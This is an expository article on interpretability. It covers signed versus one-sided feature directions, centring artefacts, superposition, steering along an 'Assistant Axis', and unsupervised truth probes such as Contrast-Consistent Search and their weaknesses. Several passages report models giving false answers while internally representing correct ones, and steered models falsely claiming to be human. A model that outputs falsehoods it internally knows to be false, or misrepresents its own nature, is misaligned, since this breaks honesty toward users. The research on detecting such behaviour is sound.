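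If "he" gives the vector $a$ and "she" gives $b$, adding any vector $t$ to both leaves their difference unchanged. In this example, $t$ is (−0.5, −0.5). Collecting more pairs doesn't help distinguish one signed axis from two detectors, because the subtraction removes $t$ from every pair. Training a probe on the same sentences doesn't help either, since a change in the probe's cut-off can offset $t$.

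### Neutral examples and one-sided interventions

We can tell the two networks apart by subtracting a neutral example from the "he" and "she" examples. In the detector network, the differences are (1, 0) for "he" and (0, 1) for "she", which are perpendicular (cosine 0). In the signed network, they are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions (cosine −1). A real network could fall between the two.

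We can also intervene on one end and check how the other changes. Suppose we erase each activation's component along "he" minus neutral. In the detector network, this sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns "he" into a neutral activation and leaves "she" unchanged. In the signed network, it turns both into (0, 0), so neither can be distinguished from neutral. We could also push a neutral activation away from "he". In the signed network, subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from (0, 0) gives the activation for "she". In the detector network, subtracting (1, 0) gives (−1, 0), which no ordinary sentence produces.

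These tests all depend on the neutral example, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. For gender we might try "The manager said they were late", but "they" is often plural, and a model may treat it as a blend of "he" and "she". If the blend sits at (0.5, 0.5) in the detector network, then "he" and "she" differ from it by (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These differences are exact opposites, so two separate detectors look like a signed axis.

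A signed axis can also be mistaken for two separate detectors. If the neutral sentence has some peculiarity that adds $s$ along a third coordinate, the two departures in the signed network are (0.5, −0.5, −$s$) and (−0.5, 0.5, −$s$), and their dot product is $s^2 - 0.5$. When $s$ is about 0.71, the dot product is zero and the signed axis looks like two perpendicular detectors.

The zero point is even harder to set for languages. A German sentence, a row of digits and a string of random letters are all neither French nor English, and each would give a different zero point.

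### Opposites that centring creates

One way to avoid choosing a neutral example is to measure everything from the average of the data. With two classes of equal size, this settles the answer in advance. The average is the midpoint $m = (\mu_+ + \mu_-)/2$, so

$$\mu_+ - m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-), \qquad \mu_- - m = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Centring makes the two means exact opposites whatever the network does. French and English come out as opposites this way, but so would unrelated categories such as teapots and sheep. Centring is easy to overlook because standard PCA routines subtract the average automatically and many people standardise their activations before training a probe.

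With more classes the effect is weaker but doesn't vanish. Suppose the class means are $K$ perpendicular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, all of length $r$, so that no class has anything to do with any other. After we subtract their average $m$, the dot product of two different classes is

$$(v_i - m)\cdot(v_j - m) = 0 - \frac{r^2}{K} - \frac{r^2}{K} + \frac{r^2}{K} = -\frac{r^2}{K},$$

and each centred vector has squared length $r^2(1 - 1/K)$. Dividing one by the other gives a cosine of

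$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

This is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three and about −0.14 for eight. So in a comparison of three languages, a cosine of −0.5 between centred French and centred English is what three unrelated vectors would give. The average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ for any $K$ centred vectors of equal length, whether or not they were perpendicular before centring, because centred vectors add up to zero.

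### Opposed pairs as cheap storage

The position of zero on an axis sometimes affects what a network computes. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the layers after it treat the two sides of zero differently. This makes it possible to store two separate detectors on one signed axis.

Elhage and colleagues studied how this happens with small networks and made-up data. Each input is a list of features $x_i$. A feature is zero most of the time, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover it as

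$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training penalises squared error, with more weight on the features that the researchers marked as important. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with each other's readings.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With $W = [1, -1]$ and no offset, the network stores the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$:

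| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Stored $h$ | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Recovery is perfect when only one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, and for (0.8, 0.5) the network underestimates the first feature and outputs zero for the second. If we stored both features on the same side, with $h = x_1 + x_2$, the input (0.8, 0) would come back as (0.8, 0.8), and the output would wrongly show both features whenever only one was active. Opposed features avoid this because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

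Whether it is worth storing two features as an opposed pair depends on how often they are active together. Suppose they matter equally and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The expected squared error of the opposed pair is then $p^2/3$. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. The opposed pair has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is about a twentieth as large. If the two features are never active together, its error is zero.

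Trained networks found this solution. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions, and made each feature inactive 80% of the time, it stored the four most important features as two opposed pairs and dropped the fifth. When features were inactive 90% of the time, it arranged all five in a pentagon. In a larger experiment, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, networks used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, as opposed pairs do. The features were independent random numbers with identical statistics, so those in a pair were unrelated and did not have opposite meanings.

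Correlations in the data affect which features end up opposite each other. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while those that always occurred together tended to be perpendicular, or to lie side by side when there wasn't enough room. "Male" and "female" rarely both apply to one pronoun, so a network might put them on one axis for that reason alone. It might do the same with French poetry and Python code, which also rarely occur together but aren't opposites in meaning. The expected arrangement is less clear for a pair such as "hot" and "cold", which exclude each other as descriptions of one object but often appear in the same paragraph.

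In such a network, the neutral test would correctly give a cosine of −1, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two ends function as opposites in the network. This matters for steering because reducing $h$ from 0.8 to 0 removes the first feature, but continuing to −0.8 adds the second, which may be completely unrelated.

All this comes from toy models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the neat geometry is specific to their setup.

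### Properties with more than two values

Properties such as language, species and nationality have more than two values. For a property with $K$ values, a researcher can look for $K$ one-sided features or for $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise contrasts. The eight languages that Marinov and colleagues studied give eight features or 28 contrasts, while a hundred languages would give 100 features or 4,950 contrasts.

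If each contrast is the difference between two of $K$ features, most contrasts are redundant. Adding mammal⇒bird to bird⇒fish gives mammal⇒fish, so $K - 1$ well-chosen contrasts determine all the others. But even the full set doesn't determine the features, because adding the same vector $t$ to all of them leaves every contrast unchanged.

Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *binary contrast*, such as mammal⇒bird, from a *binary feature*, such as whether a word denotes an animal. Their earlier framework, which used counterfactual pairs of words, covered only contrasts. For features, they also require that steering towards "animal" not change the odds of one animal against another. If steering made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", the direction would mix "animal" with something more specific.

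This requirement has a surprisingly strong consequence. Adding $\alpha\bar\ell$ to the final activation changes the log odds of "dog" over "cat" by

$$\alpha\,\bar\ell\cdot\left(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat})\right),$$

where $g(y)$ is the output vector of the word $y$ after the rescaling that makes separable concepts perpendicular. For the odds to stay the same, the dot product must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same reading along $\bar\ell$. The same argument applies to every other pair of animals, and to words that aren't animals. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable origin,

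$$\bar\ell\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

for some positive constant $b$. This is a one-sided detector. "Cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and "teapot" gives zero.

Whether the feature looks like a detector or a signed axis depends on the choice of origin, which Park and colleagues say is arbitrary. Adding a constant vector to every word's output vector raises all the scores by the same amount, so the model's predictions stay the same. If we move the origin halfway between the two groups, the detector gives $b/2$ for animals and $-b/2$ for everything else, which makes it a signed axis. The model's behaviour therefore can't settle which picture is right in this part of a language model. In the ReLU case, shifting the origin would change what the network computes.

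The feature vectors of a category's values are the corners of a shape that represents the category. Three values give a triangle and four usually give a tetrahedron. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) states that $K$ values are sure to form a simplex, which is such a shape with $K - 1$ dimensions, if for every set of probabilities we could assign to the values, some activation produces it.

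Hierarchies add right angles. In a simplified example, "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1). The step from animal to mammal, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to "animal" itself, as Park and colleagues predict. "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5, because both include "animal", so they are far from being opposites. Their difference is (0, 1, −1), and the animal part has cancelled. The sign of their relationship depends on where we measure from:

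- from the origin, the cosine is 0.5
- from "animal", it is 0
- from the midpoint of the two, it is −1

Park and colleagues estimated vectors in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They report that the geometry matched their predictions. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran their code on material that shouldn't fit those predictions. When it compared words for joy with a vector for sadness, the joy words clustered around zero, although the post argues that semantic opposites should have given negative values. It also made up five categories of random, unrelated objects, and these showed the same right angles and kind of shape. The animal categories still showed both when a random, untrained matrix replaced the output vectors.

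The joy result is weaker than it looks, because a one-sided detector for sadness should read zero for joy, and expecting a negative value already assumes a signed axis. The random categories raise a more serious problem. If the rescaling made all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, the predicted right angles would hold for any hierarchy. For example, if the average of three perpendicular unit vectors represents an invented category, the difference between any one of them and that average is perpendicular to the average, whatever the words mean. In a real model this holds only approximately, but right angles are still poor evidence that the model organises its words hierarchically.

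*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives better evidence for hierarchical structure, predicting the geometry from how often words appear near one another. In older word embeddings, successive principal components separated the branches of WordNet from coarse to fine, and the same pattern appeared in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. A component that separates plants from animals has a positive and a negative end, but centring the data would give two equally large branches opposite signs anyway.

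Nearly all of this concerns the model's output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for the intermediate layers that also covers names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth".

### Opponent units in image classifiers

The clearest examples of signed units come from vision. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recorded from cells in the monkey visual system and found that red light excited some of them and green light inhibited those same cells, while others responded in the opposite way. They called both kinds *opponent* cells. Excitation and inhibition are relative to a baseline, the cell's response without a stimulus, so the definition of opponency includes a neutral example.

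Harris, Mihai and Hare applied this definition to artificial networks in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), and extended the work in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020). Their networks classify small photographs into ten categories, such as ships and frogs. The first two layers stand for the retina, and the second has a *bottleneck* of 1 to 32 channels, through which all the visual information must pass. Up to four further layers stand for the visual cortex.

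To test responses to colour, they showed each network uniform patches of every whole-number hue from 0° to 359°, at full saturation and medium lightness. To test responses to spatial patterns, they used grey stripes at many angles, widths and offsets. The baseline was the response to a black image. A unit counted as colour-opponent if at least one hue raised its response above the baseline and another lowered it below, by any amount.

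An earlier study by Rafegas and Vanrell looked only at which image patches excited each unit, and called a unit opponent if those patches had two roughly opposite hues. Harris and colleagues object that such a unit may just respond to both colours. If red and cyan both excite a unit, it doesn't separate red from cyan, and we can't tell what it does without knowing which colours inhibit it.

When the bottleneck had one channel, nearly 100% of its units were colour-opponent. At all but the narrowest bottlenecks, up to half of the units were non-opponent. The vast majority of units in a small bottleneck were also spatially opponent. In the next layer, however, networks with a narrow bottleneck had fewer opponent units than those with a wider one. So a single network can have signed units in one layer and mostly one-sided units in the next. The results fit the idea that networks use signed units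 when channels are scarce, although Harris and colleagues didn't set out to test that.

The control experiments suggest that training on coloured images produced the opponency:

- Networks with ordinary random starting weights had no opponent units.
- Random weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones gave some opponent units, but without the arrangement by layer.
- Randomly swapping the red, green and blue channels of the training images removed most of the colour opponency and left the spatial opponency.
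- Networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour hardly matters, had much less colour opponency.

The effect was also weaker in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. Opponency in these networks declined quickly as the bottleneck widened. But they reached only 5–20% accuracy, so the results may be weak evidence about networks that work well.

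The numbers depend on using black as the neutral image. A grey baseline would have made the test nearly meaningless, because the midpoint between each hue in the test and its complement is mid-grey, (½, ½, ½). Red, for example, is (1, 0, 0) in the three colour channels, and its complement, cyan, is (0, 1, 1). Relative to grey, any unit that responds linearly to colour and is sensitive to hue would therefore be excited by one hue and inhibited by its complement, which is the centring artefact again. With black as the baseline, a linear unit is opponent only if it has a positive weight for one channel and a negative weight for another. The drawback is that a unit that responds strongly to brightness, and slightly more to red than to green, never falls below the baseline, so it counts as non-opponent.

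### Single units in language models

Asking whether a unit is signed or one-sided only makes sense if the unit has a meaning of its own. As we saw earlier, there is little reason to expect this of single coordinates in the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coordinate axes of trained models are nevertheless privileged.

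They tested 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For each property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they found the single residual-stream unit whose activation correlated most strongly with it, then measured that correlation on new examples. They repeated this after randomly rotating the coordinates. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so it changes only which directions count as units.

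The original units correlated with the properties slightly better than randomly rotated units did. The average correlation was higher by 0.018 for syntax, 0.032 for emotional ratings of words, and 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through the senses. At least 9 of the 12 models showed the advantage on each kind of property. When de Varda and colleagues matched the units of one model with those of another, the correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after rotation. A rotation chosen to maximise the correlations with the properties gave much higher correlations than the original units for every model and every target, so most of the relevant information doesn't line up with single units.

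The advantage also grew during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 after. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

We can't tell from these results whether the units are signed. De Varda and colleagues chose units by the absolute size of the correlation, so a unit whose activation falls as words become more pleasant matches as well as one whose activation rises. A unit that responds only to pleasant words would also still correlate with the whole scale. They also stress that a unit can carry more information about a property than a random direction does without representing that property alone. Looking for directions still makes sense for most purposes.

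### The Assistant Axis

A direction from a contrast is more convincing if a method that doesn't use the contrast also finds it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers train these models to behave as a helpful assistant, but the models can play other characters on request.

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They kept the responses that expressed the role and averaged the activations into *role vectors*. PCA on these vectors gave a first component with assistant-like roles such as evaluator and reviewer at one end and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. They gave PCA no information about which roles resembled the assistant and left out the model's default behaviour.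 When they added the default afterwards, it fell at the edge of the range on this component and nearer the middle on the next nine.

They then computed a contrast direction, the *Assistant Axis*, by taking the average activation during default behaviour and subtracting the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer.

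Comparing the cosine of 0.71 with the near-zero cosine of two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because the role vectors vary mainly along a few dimensions. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of their variance. Two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.23 in 19 dimensions and 0.5 in four. The agreement is still evidence that the contrast picks up a major axis of variation among the roles, but it isn't evidence that the two methods find the same direction, since a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45°.

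The two directions worked equally well in the steering experiments. Lu and colleagues still recommend the contrast direction for other models, because the first principal component is not guaranteed to have the assistant at one end. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation among the chosen roles, so a different list of roles could produce a different first component.

The axis has a clear positive end, but its negative end is only an average of hundreds of characters. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to claim to be human, with a birthplace and years of work experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. These results look more like a scale of how assistant-like the model is being, with a mixture of other things at the bottom,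 than a signed axis with a particular opposite of the assistant at its negative end. An angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the assistant, although the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

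## Unsupervised probes that use a statement and its negation

To compute a mean difference, we have to know which member of each pair has the property. We can tell whether a sentence contains "he" or "she" by reading it, but to label statements as true or false, someone has to know the answers. Where people share a misconception, they will mislabel the same statements, and a direction computed from their labels may represent what people believe instead of what is true.

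In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. They wanted a method that would still work when a language model outputs falsehoods, for example because it imitates human errors or because human raters rewarded text that merely looked right. Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. We can know that exactly one of "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" is true without knowing which.

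### How CCS works

CCS starts with a list of yes/no questions. We append "Yes" to question $i$ to get $x_i^+$ and "No" to get $x_i^-$. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. We run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.

The two activations differ in their final word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS normalises the two halves of the data separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation:

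$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu_+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu_-.$$

(Burns and colleagues also rescale each half, but say that this isn't essential.) Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth, which is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and another for the final word, which is 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No":

| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
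| Are cats mammals? No | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |

The mean difference between the halves is (0, 6), which lies entirely along the final-word coordinate, and normalisation removes it. The truth signal remains because the right answer is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. If we replaced the sum with a second question whose answer is "Yes", the averages would be (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and normalisation would turn all four activations into (0, 0). A less extreme imbalance only weakens the truth signal. When 90% of the answers are "Yes", the variance of the differences along the truth coordinate is 36% of what it would be in a balanced dataset.

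Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. The Alignment Forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an unbalanced training set can impair CCS and other unsupervised methods that use contrast pairs. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so the original tests weren't entirely unsupervised.

After normalising, CCS trains a linear probe whose output lies between 0 and 1:

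$$p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot\tilde h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

We would like $p(x)$ to be the probability that the text is true. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2.$$

The squared difference is the *consistency* term, which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The minimum is the *confidence* term, which is zero when one of the outputs is 0. The table shows why CCS needs both:

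| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe trained with only the consistency term could output 0.5 for everything, and one trained with only the confidence term could call every text false. Together, the two terms push the probe's output towards 1 for one text in each pair and towards 0 for the other. Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss.

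To answer a new question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tfrac12\left[p(x^+) + \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right].$$

CCS assigns the question to one group if the average is above 0.5, and to the other group otherwise. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$, which happens exactly when $w\cdot(\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-)$ is positive. CCS therefore classifies questions by their difference vectors alone, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. Like the other contrasts we have seen, CCS can't show whether a model stores truth as a signed axis or has separate detectors for true and false statements.

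CCS also doesn't determine which group is "Yes". The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although one probe classifies $x^+$ as true and the other classifies it as false. Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns one probe into the other. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both labellings and reported the higher one, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. They suggest that one could in principle determine the sign without labels. If statements A and B fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group that contains "A and B" is then the false group, provided that the model can evaluate such combinations.

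### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019–2021 on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts, logical implication, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The baseline was the model's own answer, *zero-shot*, meaning that they simply asked the question and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer came up half the time. As a ceiling, they trained a logistic probe with the correct labels. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

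| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | First component of differences | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| *Average of these five* | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

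CCS was four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, with most of the gain coming from T5 and GPT-J. This average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across prompt wordings.

Several further experiments supported the view that CCS had found something like truth. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, so it wasn't merely picking up a quirk of one dataset. However, all the tasks involve judging whether an answer fits a text or question, and a direction for "the answer fits" would transfer in the same way.

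Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results seem to suggest that the model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's answers simply because it was unusual.

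The clearest evidence that CCS doesn't just copy the model's output comes from a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. The prompts contained reviews with no blanks to fill, and the word "positive" or "negative" appeared near the beginning, so the model's output at the last token had little reason to be informative. A classifier based on that output reached 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%.

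### Any yes/no property fits the loss

The argument for CCS assumes that few things in a language model besides truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes/no property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. It could be whether the question mentions a banana. Take a probe with $p(x^+) = 1 - h$ and $p(x^-) = h$. Its two loss terms are

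$$\left[(1-h) - (1-h)\right]^2 = 0,$$

$$\min\{1-h,\, h\}^2 = 0,$$

where the second line holds because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The loss is as low as it can be, and the averaged output is $1-h$, so the probe sorts the questions by whether they mention a banana.

The result also extends to imperfect probes when the confidence term is corrected to treat outputs near 1 the same as outputs near 0. Given any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two classes, we can replace both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where the probe disagrees with the sorting. The probe then agrees with the sorting on every question, and its loss is unchanged.

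These theorems show that such a probe exists as a function, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to express it and training may not find it. For example, if both texts in a pair contain "banana", a direction that only detects the word gives them the same output. Outputs of (1, 1) have a loss of 2 and outputs of (0, 0) a loss of 1, both far worse than outputting 0.5 for both texts. The theorems therefore remove the principled reason for expecting CCS to find truth, but experiments are needed to show that it finds something else.

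### Distracting words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion parameters), and a version of T5 that its developers had trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, the first principal component of the difference vectors, and *k-means*, a standard algorithm that here divides these vectors into two clusters. They trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds.

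In one experiment, "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Both prompts in a pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) at classifying whether the review was positive. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed with high accuracy. The CCS probes fell into two groups depending on their random starting values, and many of them identified the added word 100% of the time.

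Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a word that both texts contain can still affect the difference between their representations. Language models seem to represent some combinations of properties along directions of their own. Suppose Chinchilla has a coordinate that is 2 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. The difference within a pair is then 4 for Banana and −4 for Shed. These differences average to zero, so normalisation doesn't remove them. If truth contributes only 2 or −2, as in the earlier example, the added word accounts for four times as much variance as truth, and PCA will find the word instead of truth.

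In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla then predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but the instruction-trained T5 showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may detect only whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the one earlier in the prompt, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

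In another version, the prompt describes Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, and shows two examples, but never gives her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while still doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, as did the probes on the instruction-trained T5. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried, so it seems to depend on the model.

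The wording of the prompt affected accuracy even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a prompt that introduced the answers of a Professor Smith who avoids common myths gave higher accuracy on Chinchilla than a plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. A prompt with the same instructions but no mention of the professor also gave higher accuracy than the plain one. A researcher without labels could not tell which prompt was better.

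Farquhar and colleagues report results for all 50 seeds, whereas the original procedure keeps only the probe with the lowest loss. When the seeds disagree, we can't tell from their spread which answer the original procedure would have returned. The supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the right answer was in the activations. The unsupervised methods missed it because something else was more prominent.

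### The pairs or the loss

Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the normalised differences and got 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is prominent in the activations. *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (Emmons, 2023) argues instead that the pairs account for almost all the performance, since standard unsupervised methods do comparably when they use the same pairs. Other researchers had repeatedly told Emmons that CCS worked because of its consistency conditions, and hardly any had mentioned the pairs.

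Subtracting the average difference before PCA removed the property in the earlier toy example, but it does little harm here. The researcher doesn't know which member of each pair is true and so can't order the pairs by truth. The truth component of the difference is therefore positive in some pairs and negative in others. If the answers are balanced, this component averages out, and normalisation mostly subtracts the difference between "Yes" and "No".

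Farquhar and colleagues add that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. Since they describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, they conclude that the consistency condition doesn't do much. That description is too strong. Laurito and colleagues show that the quantity PCA maximises contains something like both CCS terms. If $X$ and $Y$ are the readings of the two normalised activations along a direction, then

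$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The squares are large when the readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last part raises the variance when the two readings have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the results show that the CCS formula is dispensable, but opposition within pairs may still matter, because PCA on the differences also favors it.

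Fry and colleagues tested which objective CCS in effect optimises. For a direction of length one, let $\sigma_d^2$ be the mean squared reading of the differences $\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-$, and $\sigma_m^2$ that of the sums $\tilde h^+ + \tilde h^-$. A large sum is a problem for CCS because it pushes both members of the pair onto the same flat end of the curve $\sigma(z)$, where their outputs are nearly equal. Their *midpoint-displacement* loss is

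$$\lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. With $\lambda = 0$ it is simply PCA on the differences. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement, $\lambda$ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% |
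| First principal component of the differences | 73.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement, $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% |

Random directions score surprisingly high. This must be partly because the evaluation picks the better of the two signs, and it may also be because the differences vary a lot with the right answer, so that many directions partly capture it. Random directions are therefore a better baseline than 50%, and using them reduces the advantage of CCS from 21 points to about seven. The 75.6% isn't a fully unsupervised result, because Fry and colleagues used labels to choose $\lambda$.

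CCS and PCA have similar accuracy but find different directions. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17, while separate CCS runs averaged 0.78 with each other. A researcher who wanted a direction for steering could therefore get quite different vectors from the two methods.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the output of CCS as a probability. For UnifiedQA on the reading-comprehension dataset BoolQ, the probe on the encoder (the part of the model that reads the input) gave confident outputs but was 52.3% accurate, while the probe on the decoder (the part that writes the answer) was 97.8% accurate with outputs closer to 0.5.

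### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training an unsupervised probe. They cluster the pairs by their midpoints, $(h_i^+ + h_i^-)/2$, and normalise the representations of the statements and of their negations separately within each cluster. Then they train the probe as usual.

The midpoint contains what both texts share, such as "Banana", while truth cancels because one text is true and the other false. Clustering the midpoints should therefore separate Banana from Shed without separating the questions by their answers. In the Banana cluster, every "positive" text has 2 on the combined coordinate and every "negative" text has −2, so subtracting each group's average sets the coordinate to zero. Truth remains if both answers are common within the cluster. If the clusters followed topics, and nearly all the questions on one topic had the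 same answer, the subtraction would also remove truth.

They tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Distraction | Probe | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

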